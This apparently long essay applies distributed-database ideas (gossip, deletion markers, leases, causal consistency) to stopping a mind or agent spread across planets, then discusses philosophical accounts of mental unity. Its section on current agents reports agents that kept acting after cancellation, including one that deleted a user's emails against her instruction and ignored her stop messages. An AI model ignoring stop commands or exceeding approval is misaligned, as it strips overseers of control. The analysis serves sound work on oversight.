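With only three sites, whoever sets the mark can send it directly to the other two. Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989), in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*, studied a directory that Xerox kept on several hundred servers around the world. Sending each update directly to every server was quick but not entirely reliable, because message queues overflowed and senders didn't always know about every server. Demers and colleagues therefore used the mathematics of epidemics to study ways for servers to pass updates on by gossip.

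In a method called anti-entropy, each site regularly picks another at random, and the two compare their whole databases and resolve any differences. An update eventually reaches every site. If sites only send updates and never request them, an update takes about log₂ n + ln n rounds to reach all n sites, or roughly 17 rounds for a thousand sites.

Once most sites know about a stop, the rest find out faster by asking than by waiting to be told. Suppose a tenth of the sites are still uninformed. If every site asks a random partner for news, a site stays uninformed only when its partner is uninformed too, so the uninformed share falls to 1 percent in the next round and 0.01 percent in the one after. If informed sites send the news to random partners instead, most of them contact a site that already has it, and the share falls only to about 4 percent and then to a little under 2 percent. Sites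 should therefore keep asking whether anyone has ordered a stop, rather than just waiting to hear.

The other method, rumour mongering, uses less traffic. A site passes a new update to other sites, and each time it contacts one that already has the update, it stops passing it on with probability 1/k. The update can therefore stop spreading before it reaches every site. By Demers and colleagues' estimate, about 20 percent of sites miss the update when k is 1, and about 6 percent when k is 2. If the update were a stop command, those sites would keep running indefinitely.

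Distance can make this worse. Sites usually contact nearby partners to save traffic, and Demers and colleagues describe two neighbouring sites, far from all the others, that keep choosing each other until both stop spreading the update. Earth and the Moon could do this with a stop command while a thousand sites on Mars kept running. Demers and colleagues recommend backing up rumours with occasional anti-entropy, which guarantees that every site eventually receives the update. But because partners are chosen at random, there is no time by which every site is certain to have received it, though the chance that any site is still missing it shrinks exponentially.

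### Why a deletion needs a marker

A stop mark can spread because it can be copied, whereas erasing a record leaves nothing to copy. Suppose Earth withdraws Okafor's permission to borrow the ship and erases the record of it. Mars still has the record, so when the two next compare databases, the exchange restores it on Earth. To prevent such "resurrected" items, Demers and colleagues replace a deleted item with a death certificate, a dated marker that spreads like any other data and removes older copies of the item wherever it reaches them.

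The markers would eventually fill the storage, so sites have to discard them at some point. They can do so safely once every site has received the marker, but in a network of several hundred sites, at least one is likely to be out of contact for hours or days. Demers and colleagues also consider the simpler rule of keeping markers for a fixed time, such as 30 days. That would cover a 20-day blackout, but a site that came back after 40 days could restore Okafor's permission everywhere. To address this, a few sites can keep dormant copies of each marker for much longer. If an old record reaches one of these sites, the marker becomes active and spreads again. Demers and colleagues calculated that this would let Xerox's system keep track of deletions for several years instead of 30 days, in the same amount of storage.

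A reactivated marker must keep its original date. Suppose Earth withdrew Okafor's permission in January and restored it in March, and in April an old copy of the permission reactivates the January marker. If the marker took April's date, it would also cancel the March permission. Each marker therefore carries a second date that controls how long it spreads, while the original date still determines which records it cancels.

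A marker removes copies of a record, but not what a site has derived from it. If the Mars site had written a summary of its customers' rights, that summary could still say that Okafor may borrow the ship after every site had deleted the permission itself. This is another reason for a mind to record what its conclusions depend on. *Always-On Agents* describes the problem as a general weakness of agents built on language models, in which nothing prevents a deleted record from surviving in a derived copy or an expired permission from authorizing an action. The survey classified 435 works and found that they focus more on how agents accumulate and retrieve stored information than on how agents govern or discard it.

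### Old permissions and new contents

A withdrawn permission can also arrive in the wrong order relative to other changes. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, in *Zanzibar*, describe the system that decides who may see what in Google's Drive, Photos, YouTube and other services. It stores more than two trillion access lists and replicates them in data centres around the world. Google's engineers designed it to prevent what they call the "new enemy" problem, of which they give two examples:

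- Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document, then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, he can read text that Charlie added after Alice had shut him out.
- Alice removes Bob from a folder, then asks Charlie to move new documents into it, where they inherit the folder's permissions. If a server applies the second change without the first, Bob can read the new documents.

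Causal consistency would prevent both mistakes if the system carried all the messages. But Alice might ask Charlie by telephone, as in Lamport's example of the two friends. Zanzibar therefore relies on timestamps from a database with closely synchronized clocks. If one change led to another, by whatever route, the first has the earlier timestamp. When Charlie saves his text, Zanzibar issues a token containing the current time, and the application stores the token with the text. When someone later tries to read the text, Zanzibar must use a copy of the permissions at least as recent as the token, which will include Bob's removal.

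Bob may still be able to read the old text for a while. Its token dates from before his removal, so a server may check his access against a copy that still lists him. Pang and colleagues accept this because using the latest permissions for every check would require slow communication between continents and make the service less available.

The same limit applies to a stop command. Causal ordering can ensure that the Mars site has the stop order before it acts on any instruction Earth sent later. But until the order arrives, causal ordering can't prevent the site from lending the ship under a permission it has held for months. Whatever the site does in that time is concurrent with the withdrawal of the permission, so causal consistency allows it.

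### Permission that expires

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) treats withdrawn permissions as a problem of consistency between copies. The permission an agent holds is a copy of an earlier decision, and withdrawing it is a write that the agent hasn't yet seen. Parakhin compares how many unauthorized actions an agent can take under several ways of ending a permission. If the agent takes v actions per unit of time, the maximum is v × d when a message withdrawing the permission takes time d to take effect, and v × T when the permission expires after time T. If the permission covers only n actions, the maximum is n, however fast the agent works. The simulations gave exactly these values, so they mostly confirm the arithmetic.

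The next table applies the formulas to a Mars site 22 light-minutes away that takes 100 actions a second.

| Method | Most actions after Earth decides to stop Mars | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| A message withdrawing the permission | 132,000 | No limit |
| A permission that lasts 30 minutes | 180,000 | The same limit, and Mars halts |
| A permission for 50 actions | 50 | The same limit, and Mars halts |

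Counting actions, which Parakhin favours, works badly over such distances. The Mars site would use up 50 actions in half a second and then wait 44 minutes for a new permission. To keep working while it waited, it would need permission for 264,000 actions, which is a looser limit than 30 minutes. A count makes more sense for rare and important actions, such as lending the ship.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced permissions that expire. A computer with a lease on a file can use its own copy for a set time, for example ten seconds, without asking the server, and the server can't change the file during that time without the computer's approval. A server that regularly renews everybody's leases can end one by leaving it out of the next renewal. If a stop command works this way, the server gives it by not sending a message, so a broken link can't block it.

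Suppose Earth continuously sends the Mars site permissions to act, each valid for 30 minutes from the moment Earth sends it. They take 22 minutes to arrive, so each has 8 minutes left when it reaches Mars. If Earth decides at noon that the Mars site must stop, the following happens:

1. Earth sends no more permissions.
2. The last one, which Earth sent just before noon, reaches Mars at 12:22.
3. It expires at 12:30, and the Mars site stops.

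If the link also fails, the last permission to arrive will be an earlier one, so the Mars site will stop sooner. Earth can also send a stop mark, which will stop the site at 12:22 if it gets through.

As with a limit on staleness, the disadvantage is that an outage of more than 8 minutes halts the Mars site even when nothing is wrong with it, because the site can't distinguish a decision to stop it from a broken relay. In general, if a permission lasts for a time T, the delay is d, and the site allows a margin ε for errors in its clock, then

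longest time to stop = T

longest outage without a halt = T − d − ε.

So each extra minute of outage that the site can survive adds a minute to the time it may run after Earth has decided to stop it. To keep working through a 20-day blackout, the Mars site would need permissions that last more than 20 days, and stopping it could take just as long. The mind could, however, set a different term for each permission. If permission to lend the ship expired after 30 minutes and permission to heat the greenhouse after a year, a site that lost contact would soon stop promising the ship to others but could still keep its plants from freezing.

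All this assumes that the clocks on Earth and Mars agree to within a known margin. A slow clock on Mars is dangerous because the site would keep using a permission that had expired, whereas a fast one would only stop the site early. The margin can be small because ordinary crystal clocks drift very little. Gray and Cheriton point out that clocks don't even have to show the same time if they run at nearly the same rate, because the server can state how long a lease lasts. That is less useful between planets because, without a shared time, the Mars site can't tell how long a permission took to arrive. To be safe, it has to count from the moment it requested the permission. The reply arrives 44 minutes after the request, so a 30-minute permission would already have expired.

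Expiry also works only if something enforces it. The dock could release the ship only with a current permission. The dock's clock would then determine whether the permission had expired, and a faulty Mars site couldn't override it.

### Agents that kept going

Stop commands for current AI agents often carry weaker guarantees than an operator might expect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* notes that MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, treats task cancellation as eventually consistent. A2A, a standard for communication between agents, supports only an attempt to cancel. According to *Airlock* (2026), A2A also has no command to cancel all tasks, so an operator has to list them and cancel each one.

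*Nexus* (2026) presents a system for running agents' work on many machines. In one test, each task had twelve stages, and the experimenters requested cancellation after the third. The system recorded every task as cancelled, but only the programs that checked for a cancellation before each stage stopped there, and the others completed all twelve.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found similar problems in widely used toolkits for building agents. An action could take effect after the toolkit had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. When a toolkit paused one branch of an agent's work to wait for a person's approval, a parallel branch could carry on and act. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the toolkit that every action has to pass through, similar to the dock that checks permissions.

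An agent can also lose an instruction it received. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete but to do nothing until she approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that her inbox was much larger than the one she had tested the agent on, and that the rule apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory as it compressed the mail. The agent began deleting emails. Yue's messages from her phone didn't stop it, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. When she later asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is only weak evidence that the rule had stayed in its memory, since her question had just reminded it of the rule.

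Stopping an agent can take hours even when its operator is a large company, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

### Evidence that a stop took effect

A record at the Moon site that Earth cancelled a voyage doesn't show whether Mars received the cancellation, acted on it or later reversed it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, studied this gap in teams of AI agents. In their main example, an agent learns that somebody has withdrawn approval for a purchase, places the order anyway, and then must cancel it by a deadline. The records may show a cancellation that succeeded and lasted, or they may be complete and contain no valid cancellation. If the records are incomplete, the right verdict is "undetermined", since a cancellation might have gone unrecorded.

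Yu and colleagues tested how much depends on such evidence with 450 pairs of runs, each pair under the same rules. Human annotators judged that in 398 pairs, one run had fulfilled its duty and the other had violated it. The researchers then removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether an agent had received a message, whether an action depended on it, or whether a repair was still in place at the deadline. This made the two runs' records identical, so that no judge could tell them apart, in 328 of the 398 pairs (82.4 percent), compared with 4 pairs before the removal. Restoring the evidence made the runs distinguishable again in 321 of the 328 pairs.

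In one pair, both runs recorded the same repair to a server's encryption settings, but a later change undid it in one of them. Anyone who saw only the repair would have thought both had succeeded. A stop command can fail in the same way if a site stops and then restarts from a saved copy of its earlier state.

The 82.4 percent comes from pairs that the experimenters built to test these kinds of evidence, so it doesn't show how often ordinary records lack them. Yu and colleagues also had annotators examine 360 unaltered runs. The annotators found 43 violations and couldn't reach a verdict on 29 runs. Some of the runs came from a collection of failed tasks, so the violation rate may be higher than usual. In 29 of the 43 violations, the problem was an assumption that the agent's evidence didn't support, rather than a missed cancellation. For instance, an agent promised a shipment after failing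 to find out whether the goods were in stock.

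## Where terms made for storage fail to describe minds

A stop mark is a stored record, so terms made for storage describe it well. Most of what a mind contains is less like a record. Sites can also keep their records in perfect agreement without forming a mind. Either fact could undermine the idea that a mind's degree of unity is the strongest consistency model it satisfies.

### Four kinds of unity

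"Unity" can mean several things that don't always occur together. Sites share access to information if each can use what the others have learned. They are rationally coherent if their beliefs and intentions fit together by the ordinary standards of good reasoning. They have joint agency if they act together toward common aims.

Unity of experience concerns what it is like to be a mind. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) borrow an example from Proust, in which Marcel feels warm tea in his mouth, tastes a madeleine and remembers his days in Combray. His experiences are unified because there is something it is like to have them together. If one person tasted the madeleine and another remembered Combray, nobody would have both experiences together.

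A company can have joint agency without unity of experience. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) argues tentatively that groups such as companies and courts are agents but lack consciousness. A person can also lack rational coherence and still be one agent. In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis recalls once holding three beliefs that couldn't all be true: that Nassau Street ran more or less east to west, that a nearby railroad ran north to south, and that the two were almost parallel.

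### Rivals who share every record

Suppose two shipping companies are trying to put each other out of business, but keep their prices, bids and schedules in one linearizable database. Neither ever reads an out-of-date value, and they never disagree about the order of events. For these items they are about as unified as the definition of linearizability allows, even though their goals conflict.

Agreement between replicas is not sufficient for joint agency, even when the replicas include intentions. A defender of the definition could answer that a mind's stored items include its intentions, which the companies keep private. But if the companies published their intentions, one could read that the other had decided to bid 300 for a ship, and bid 310. Complete agreement about who wants what would only make them better at competing. The definition could instead require the companies to have an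 intention in common, such as sending one particular ship to Ceres. They would be cooperating if both acted on it, but they could also both store it and ignore it. A consistency model restricts only what a site can read, so it can't ensure that the site acts on a stored intention.

### Identical reasoners without a link

Suppose the sites on Earth and Mars run the same program from the same starting state, and then lose contact. They need to change their radio code together, which the two generals could never guarantee by messenger. Both sites see a distant star explode. Each calculates when the other will see it and decides to change the code two hours after the later sighting. The sites change it together without exchanging a message.

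The example shows that sites can act in concert without messages, but it doesn't show that they can do so without agreement, because their replicas agree. Lamport's state machine also relies on the fact that sites reach the same state when they carry out the same commands in the same order. A consistency model restricts the results of reads but not how they are produced, so the two sites could satisfy even linearizability without a link. Better evidence that agency doesn't require agreement comes from Lewis, who acted as one person while his beliefs conflicted, and from a mind that leaves every promise of the ship to the Moon site and is only eventually consistent about everything else.

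The match between identical reasoners also ends as soon as a customer asks only one site for the ship, and neither site can find out what only the other has learned. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) adopt a view that counts minds by how closely information connects their parts. On that view, two sites with no connection would be separate conscious subjects, each with its own stream of experience, even if their thoughts matched.

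| Case | Shared access to information | Rational coherence | Joint agency | Unity of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals with one database | Yes, for everything in it | Only within each rival | No | No sign of it |
| Identical reasoners without a link | No | While their inputs match | In effect, while their inputs match | Probably not |
| A company or court | Partial | Varies | Yes | Probably not |
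| Lewis before he noticed his mistake | Partial | No | Yes | Presumably |

### Graded beliefs that depend on one another

Beliefs come in degrees, and sites often combine them instead of choosing between them. The main example in Schwitzgebel and Nelson's 2023 paper is an orbiting computer, Aleph, linked to 200 humanoid robots on the planet below. Twenty of the robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen judge that 50 percent are blue, and four judge that 70 percent are. Aleph could adopt the majority's figure, take the average of 54 percent, or give a probability of 0.8 to the majority's judgement and 0.2 to the other. The average would be a figure that no robot wrote, whereas a read of an ordinary stored value returns something that somebody wrote.

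Consistency models can handle this case because they also apply to items that behave in other ways. A counter that adds up entries from several sites returns a total that no site wrote. Aleph could store the robots' reports and calculate its estimate from them, as the mind did with its evidence about the hull.

The connections between beliefs are harder to represent. When the Moon site finds a crack in the hull, the mind should also revise its beliefs about the spring voyage, the dock it has reserved and the guarantees it has sold. But a database changes only the items that somebody writes. If all the mind's beliefs counted as one item, any two changes made separately would conflict, even if one concerned the hull and the other a greenhouse's temperature. The mind could instead record which beliefs depend on which others, as PlanFence does for plans, but that covers only the connections somebody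 thought to record.

### What counts as a read

The designers of a database decide what its users can ask, so everyone knows what counts as a read. A mind has no such fixed interface. In an example from Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. When he hears her name, he can say at once where she lives, but when somebody asks who lives in 23-H, he can't answer. Elga and Rayo compare this to two phone books, one sorted by name and the other by number, which contain the same listings but make different questions easy to answer.

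Elga and Rayo describe such a mind with an access table, which lists what information it can access under each condition, such as hearing a name or hearing an apartment number. These conditions could serve as the missing interface. Elga and Rayo note that database designers face the same problem, since making information easy to reach for one purpose often makes it harder to reach for another.

However, the choice of conditions affects how consistent a mind appears. In another of their examples, a crime witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but just as confidently helps a police artist draw a man with a fat, beardless face. If the culprit's face is a single stored item, her reads keep returning two different values although nobody has changed it, which even eventual consistency forbids. If the face she recognizes and the face she draws are separate items,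 reads of each item always agree, and she is linearizable.

Elga and Rayo recommend conditions fine enough to account for as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a systematic description. This is sensible, but it makes a mind's level of agreement depend partly on who describes it. The problem is smaller when a mind deals with outsiders. Ito and Okafor both know what they asked for and what each site answered, so the ship's promises form a definite history.

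### Memories that change and skills that nobody can read out

Recalling an event can alter the memory of it. Someone may add a detail while telling a story and later remember it as part of what happened. Storage terms cover operations that both return a value and change what is stored, such as taking the first name from a waiting list. But if every act of remembering works this way, the mind loses fast reads. Attiya and Welch's methods make either reads or writes instantaneous but slow the other. If a single kind of operation must do both, their limit implies that the longest one takes at least half the longest delay, or ten minutes when Mars is 20 light-minutes away. Mahajan and colleagues' theorem about causal consistency wouldn't apply directly either, because it assumes that reading an item doesn't change it. A designer could avoid these problems by keeping the original record unchanged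 and storing each recollection separately, though human memory doesn't seem to work that way.

Skills are even less like records. Elga and Rayo ask whether you normally loop the lace around your right thumb when you tie your shoes. Many people have to go through the motions to find out. Cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, but most of them say the opposite when they explain how to ride. One patient with a visual disorder couldn't report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, yet she could post the card through the slot without difficulty.

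Elga and Rayo answer that the information is available for one kind of action and not for another, so an access table can include it. For an artificial mind, engineers could also copy a whole trained system and give it a version number, so that Mars had version 12 of the ship-docking skill. That would work well while only one site practised. If Earth and Mars each practised for a month during a blackout, they would have two different skills and no list of separate changes to exchange. A site also couldn't withdraw one bad lesson from a skill the way it can withdraw a permission.

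Clarke, who proposed designing minds for causal consistency, objects to storage terms more generally. He doubts that low-level reality has anything like stored items, and argues in his LessWrong comment that it has only causes and effects and doesn't maintain invariants. He therefore prefers to think about agency using a graph of events rather than a record of reads and writes.

But a database, too, is only causes and effects at the lowest level. Its disks contain magnetized regions, and it is accurate to describe these as stored items because engineers built the hardware to behave that way. Nobody built the human brain to do so, so whether a mind has parts that act like stored items has to be checked case by case. A list of promises probably acts like stored items, but the skill of riding a bicycle probably doesn't.

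### When the order of experience differs from the order in the brain

Consistency models may be less suited to measuring the unity of consciousness than they seem. A conscious mind appears to have one stream of events in one order, but it isn't clear what fixes that order. In *Time markers and temporal illusions*, Arstila distinguishes when something happens in the world (event time), when the brain processes that produce the experience of it occur (brain time), and when it seems to happen (subjective time).

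Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the observer*, deny that the subjective order of events has to match their order in the brain. It would match if everything came together at one place in the brain and became conscious in order of arrival. They call this idea the Cartesian Theater and replace it with a "Multiple Drafts" model, in which different parts of the brain detect different features and the results are open to constant revision. In their view there is no single, definitive stream of consciousness.

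Part of their case rests on an illusion of motion. Somebody sees a flash in one place and, a moment later, another flash somewhere else, and reports that something moved from the first place to the second. The brain can't work out the direction of the motion until it has processed the second flash. So the order of processing seems to be first flash, second flash, motion, while the reported order is first flash, motion, second flash. There are two ways to explain this:

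- On the Stalinesque reading, named after Stalin's staged trials, the brain rearranges the material before it becomes conscious. The person really does experience the motion before the second flash.
- On the Orwellian reading, named after the falsified archives in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the person experiences the second flash first, and the brain then alters the memory.

Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that nothing could show which reading is correct. One reading would have to be correct if there were a Cartesian Theater, so they reject the Theater.

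A spread-out mind does both kinds of revision. Causal consistency works in the Stalinesque way when the Mars site receives the cancellation of the trip at 12:21 but withholds it until the report of the crack arrives at 1 p.m. Causal convergence works in the Orwellian way when the site receives Earth's promise at 12:15 and inserts it before its own promise. An observer can tell the two apart by querying the Mars site in the meantime and comparing the answer with the site's later records, because each read of a database has a definite time and result. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, consciousness has nothing that corresponds to such a read.

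Arstila criticizes the positive part of Dennett and Kinsbourne's account, which suggests two ways the brain could order events without relying on when signals arrive. It might attach something like a postmark to each event, or line events up by their content, as an editor can match a soundtrack to a film by looking for abrupt changes in both. Dennett and Kinsbourne prefer the second method as more biologically plausible. Arstila objects that it only adjusts the timing of events that are already there, so it can't explain why people see a motion that never occurred. The adjustment could also take place before anything reached the Cartesian Theater, so the method is compatible with the view they reject. These are good objections to the mechanism, but they don't provide the missing test that would distinguish the Stalinesque reading from the Orwellian one.

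Later experiments haven't settled whether the order in which people experience events matches the order in the brain. When a moving object repeatedly changes colour and direction at the same moment, people report that the colour changes 60 to 100 milliseconds earlier. Arstila says that Semir Zeki and colleagues explain this by proposing that the brain processes colour faster than motion. If so, the experienced order follows the order in the brain. Nishida and Johnston think people misjudge the timing, partly because detecting a change of direction requires comparing the object's position at three moments, while detecting a change of colour requires comparing its colour at only two.

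### Why consistency levels don't measure unity of consciousness

If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, there is no record of conscious reads for a consistency model to allow or forbid, so the unity of consciousness has no consistency level. If they are wrong, such a record exists, but people's reports may not reveal it, because the same reports could come from either a mind that delayed its experiences or one that rewrote its memories.

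Even a complete record would omit what makes experiences unified. Two friends at a concert may hear the same notes in the same order, but each has a separate stream of experience. Agreement between replicas is also transitive. If Earth's replica matches the Moon's and the Moon's matches Mars's, then Earth's matches Mars's. Unity of experience may not be transitive. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's 2025 paper describes two alien brains that share a little tissue. At first, each has a million experiences of its own and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor, so they plausibly count as two subjects. If the brains slowly fuse until they share a million experiences and differ only in a green dot and a red dot, they plausibly count as one. Each dot is then unified with all the shared experiences but not with the other dot.

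Global workspace theories offer the best chance of connecting consistency with consciousness. They hold that information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for processes such as speech and planning to use. Schwitzgebel, in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, points out that an AI system could make information available to some processes and not to others. If such a mind were spread across several sites, a consistency model would partly describe this arrangement by specifying what each site must have received before it acts. But it couldn't determine how many processes must receive the information, or how soon, for the mind to have a single experience.

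### Fragmented belief

Philosophers have other terms for minds whose parts disagree, and we can use the ship example to compare those terms with consistency models. At 12:10 the Moon and Earth sites know about the crack, but the Mars site believes the ship is fit and promises it to Okafor.

Lewis would describe this mind as fragmented. He explained his own mistake about Nassau Street by saying that different fragments of his beliefs guided him in different situations, and that they never all guided him at once. On his account, a body of information affirms whatever any one of its fragments affirms, and he applies this to data banks and encyclopedias as well as to people. So at 12:10 the mind believes both that the ship is fit and that it is unfit, but it doesn't believe the contradiction, because no fragment contains both beliefs. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reports that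 Robert Stalnaker similarly used separate belief states to help explain why people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

An access table for the ship would look like this:

| Condition at 12:10 | Information available |
|---|---|
| Somebody asks Earth or the Moon site for the ship | The hull is cracked, and Ito has been promised the ship |
| Somebody asks the Mars site for the ship | The ship is fit, and nobody has been promised it |

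Elga and Rayo reject the rule that a mind believes whatever appears in any row of its table. They attribute a belief to a fragmented mind only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with that belief. By this standard, it may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong to say that the whole mind believes the ship is fit. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives each condition its own set of degrees of belief, so one mind can be 30 percent confident on Earth and 80 percent confident on Mars that the ship will fly.

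Fragmentation also describes failures that have nothing to do with delay. Most people know the word "dreamt", but many can't immediately think of an English word that ends in "mt". Similarly, the Moon site could store records of both the crack and the promise to Ito and still fail to connect them when somebody asked whether the promise was safe. This could happen even if every replica were up to date and the system satisfied its consistency model. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers even the picture of information stored in separate fragments a crude simplification.

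On the other hand, Lewis's account doesn't cover how long the fragments last or what must happen for them to join. He warns against reasoning from a mixture of fragments, but the Mars site can't follow that advice unless it can tell which of its beliefs belong together. Consistency models are more useful here. Under causal consistency with grouped reads, for example, the site never combines the news that the trip is cancelled with the old belief that the hull is sound.

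### Rational unity

Rovane (1997) defines a person by a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within a single point of view. Metapsychology's review of her book, titled *The Bounds of Agency*, contrasts this with Locke's view, which ties a person to unity of consciousness. On Rovane's account, several human beings could form one person, and one human being could contain several. In *Why do individuals matter?* (Rovane, 2006), she adds that people who undertake something together already achieve, to a degree, the kind of unity an individual person has.

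This explains the difference between the three sites and the rival companies. If the sites are committed to reasoning as one, the two promises are a mistake that the mind has to correct, whichever site made them. If they aren't, Earth and Mars have made competing offers. The records could be the same in both cases, so a consistency model can't distinguish the two cases.

However, the Mars site can share a commitment to reason as one and still not know about the crack. Nor does the commitment help distinguish a promise that no message could have arrived in time to prevent from one that the site made because the Moon's report was an hour late. The commitment must also be present at every site. If the Moon site gave it up at noon, the Mars site would go on treating the Moon's decisions as its own until at least 12:20. Rovane's account specifies what the sites have to agree on to be one person,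 and consistency models can describe how that agreement spreads or breaks down.

### An indeterminate number of persons

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that a system like Aleph and its robots may have no definite number of minds. If all the thinking took place in Aleph, there would be one mind with many cameras, whereas if the robots did the thinking and Aleph only relayed their messages, there would be 200 minds. Designers could move from one arrangement to the other in tiny steps, and it would be surprising if a single added connection turned many minds into one.

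They mention three ways to resist this conclusion. The first is to count bodies instead of minds, which they set aside because they are interested in persons as thinkers. The second is to expect the system to change suddenly at some point, as water does when it freezes, but they see no reason why every possible design should. The third is to hold that facts about experience are always sharp, even when the underlying processes change smoothly. In that case, two systems could behave almost identically even though one contained 201 streams of experience and the other contained only one.

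Their argument also counts against measuring unity by consistency levels. A mind is linearizable only if all its histories are, so one late message in a century would put it below that level, along with a mind that breaks the rule every hour. A more gradual measure could record how often a mind breaks a rule and how long each lapse lasts, but it would go beyond the consistency model.

For Schwitzgebel and Nelson, unity depends on whether the connections are swift, "thick" (rich in content) and direct. Consistency models ignore thickness and directness. Earth and Mars could exchange one short message a day and still be linearizable about a single item, which would hardly make them one mind. By the same three criteria, Earth and the Moon, whose signals take a little over a second to travel between them, could be closer to forming one mind than either is with Mars. If Earth asked the Moon site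 what it believed about the hull, this might then be something between introspection and communication.

But their case leaves out the main difficulty of a mind spread over planets, because they assume that signals cross the gaps "without meaningful delay". They don't consider what happens when one robot makes a promise while the news that should have stopped it is still on the way. They do ask whether a promise that one robot speaks is made by that robot alone or by the whole system. Okafor would want to know the same about the Mars site, since the answer determines who owes him a ship. Vector clocks can show that nobody had told the Mars site about the crack or about Ito, but not whose promise it was.
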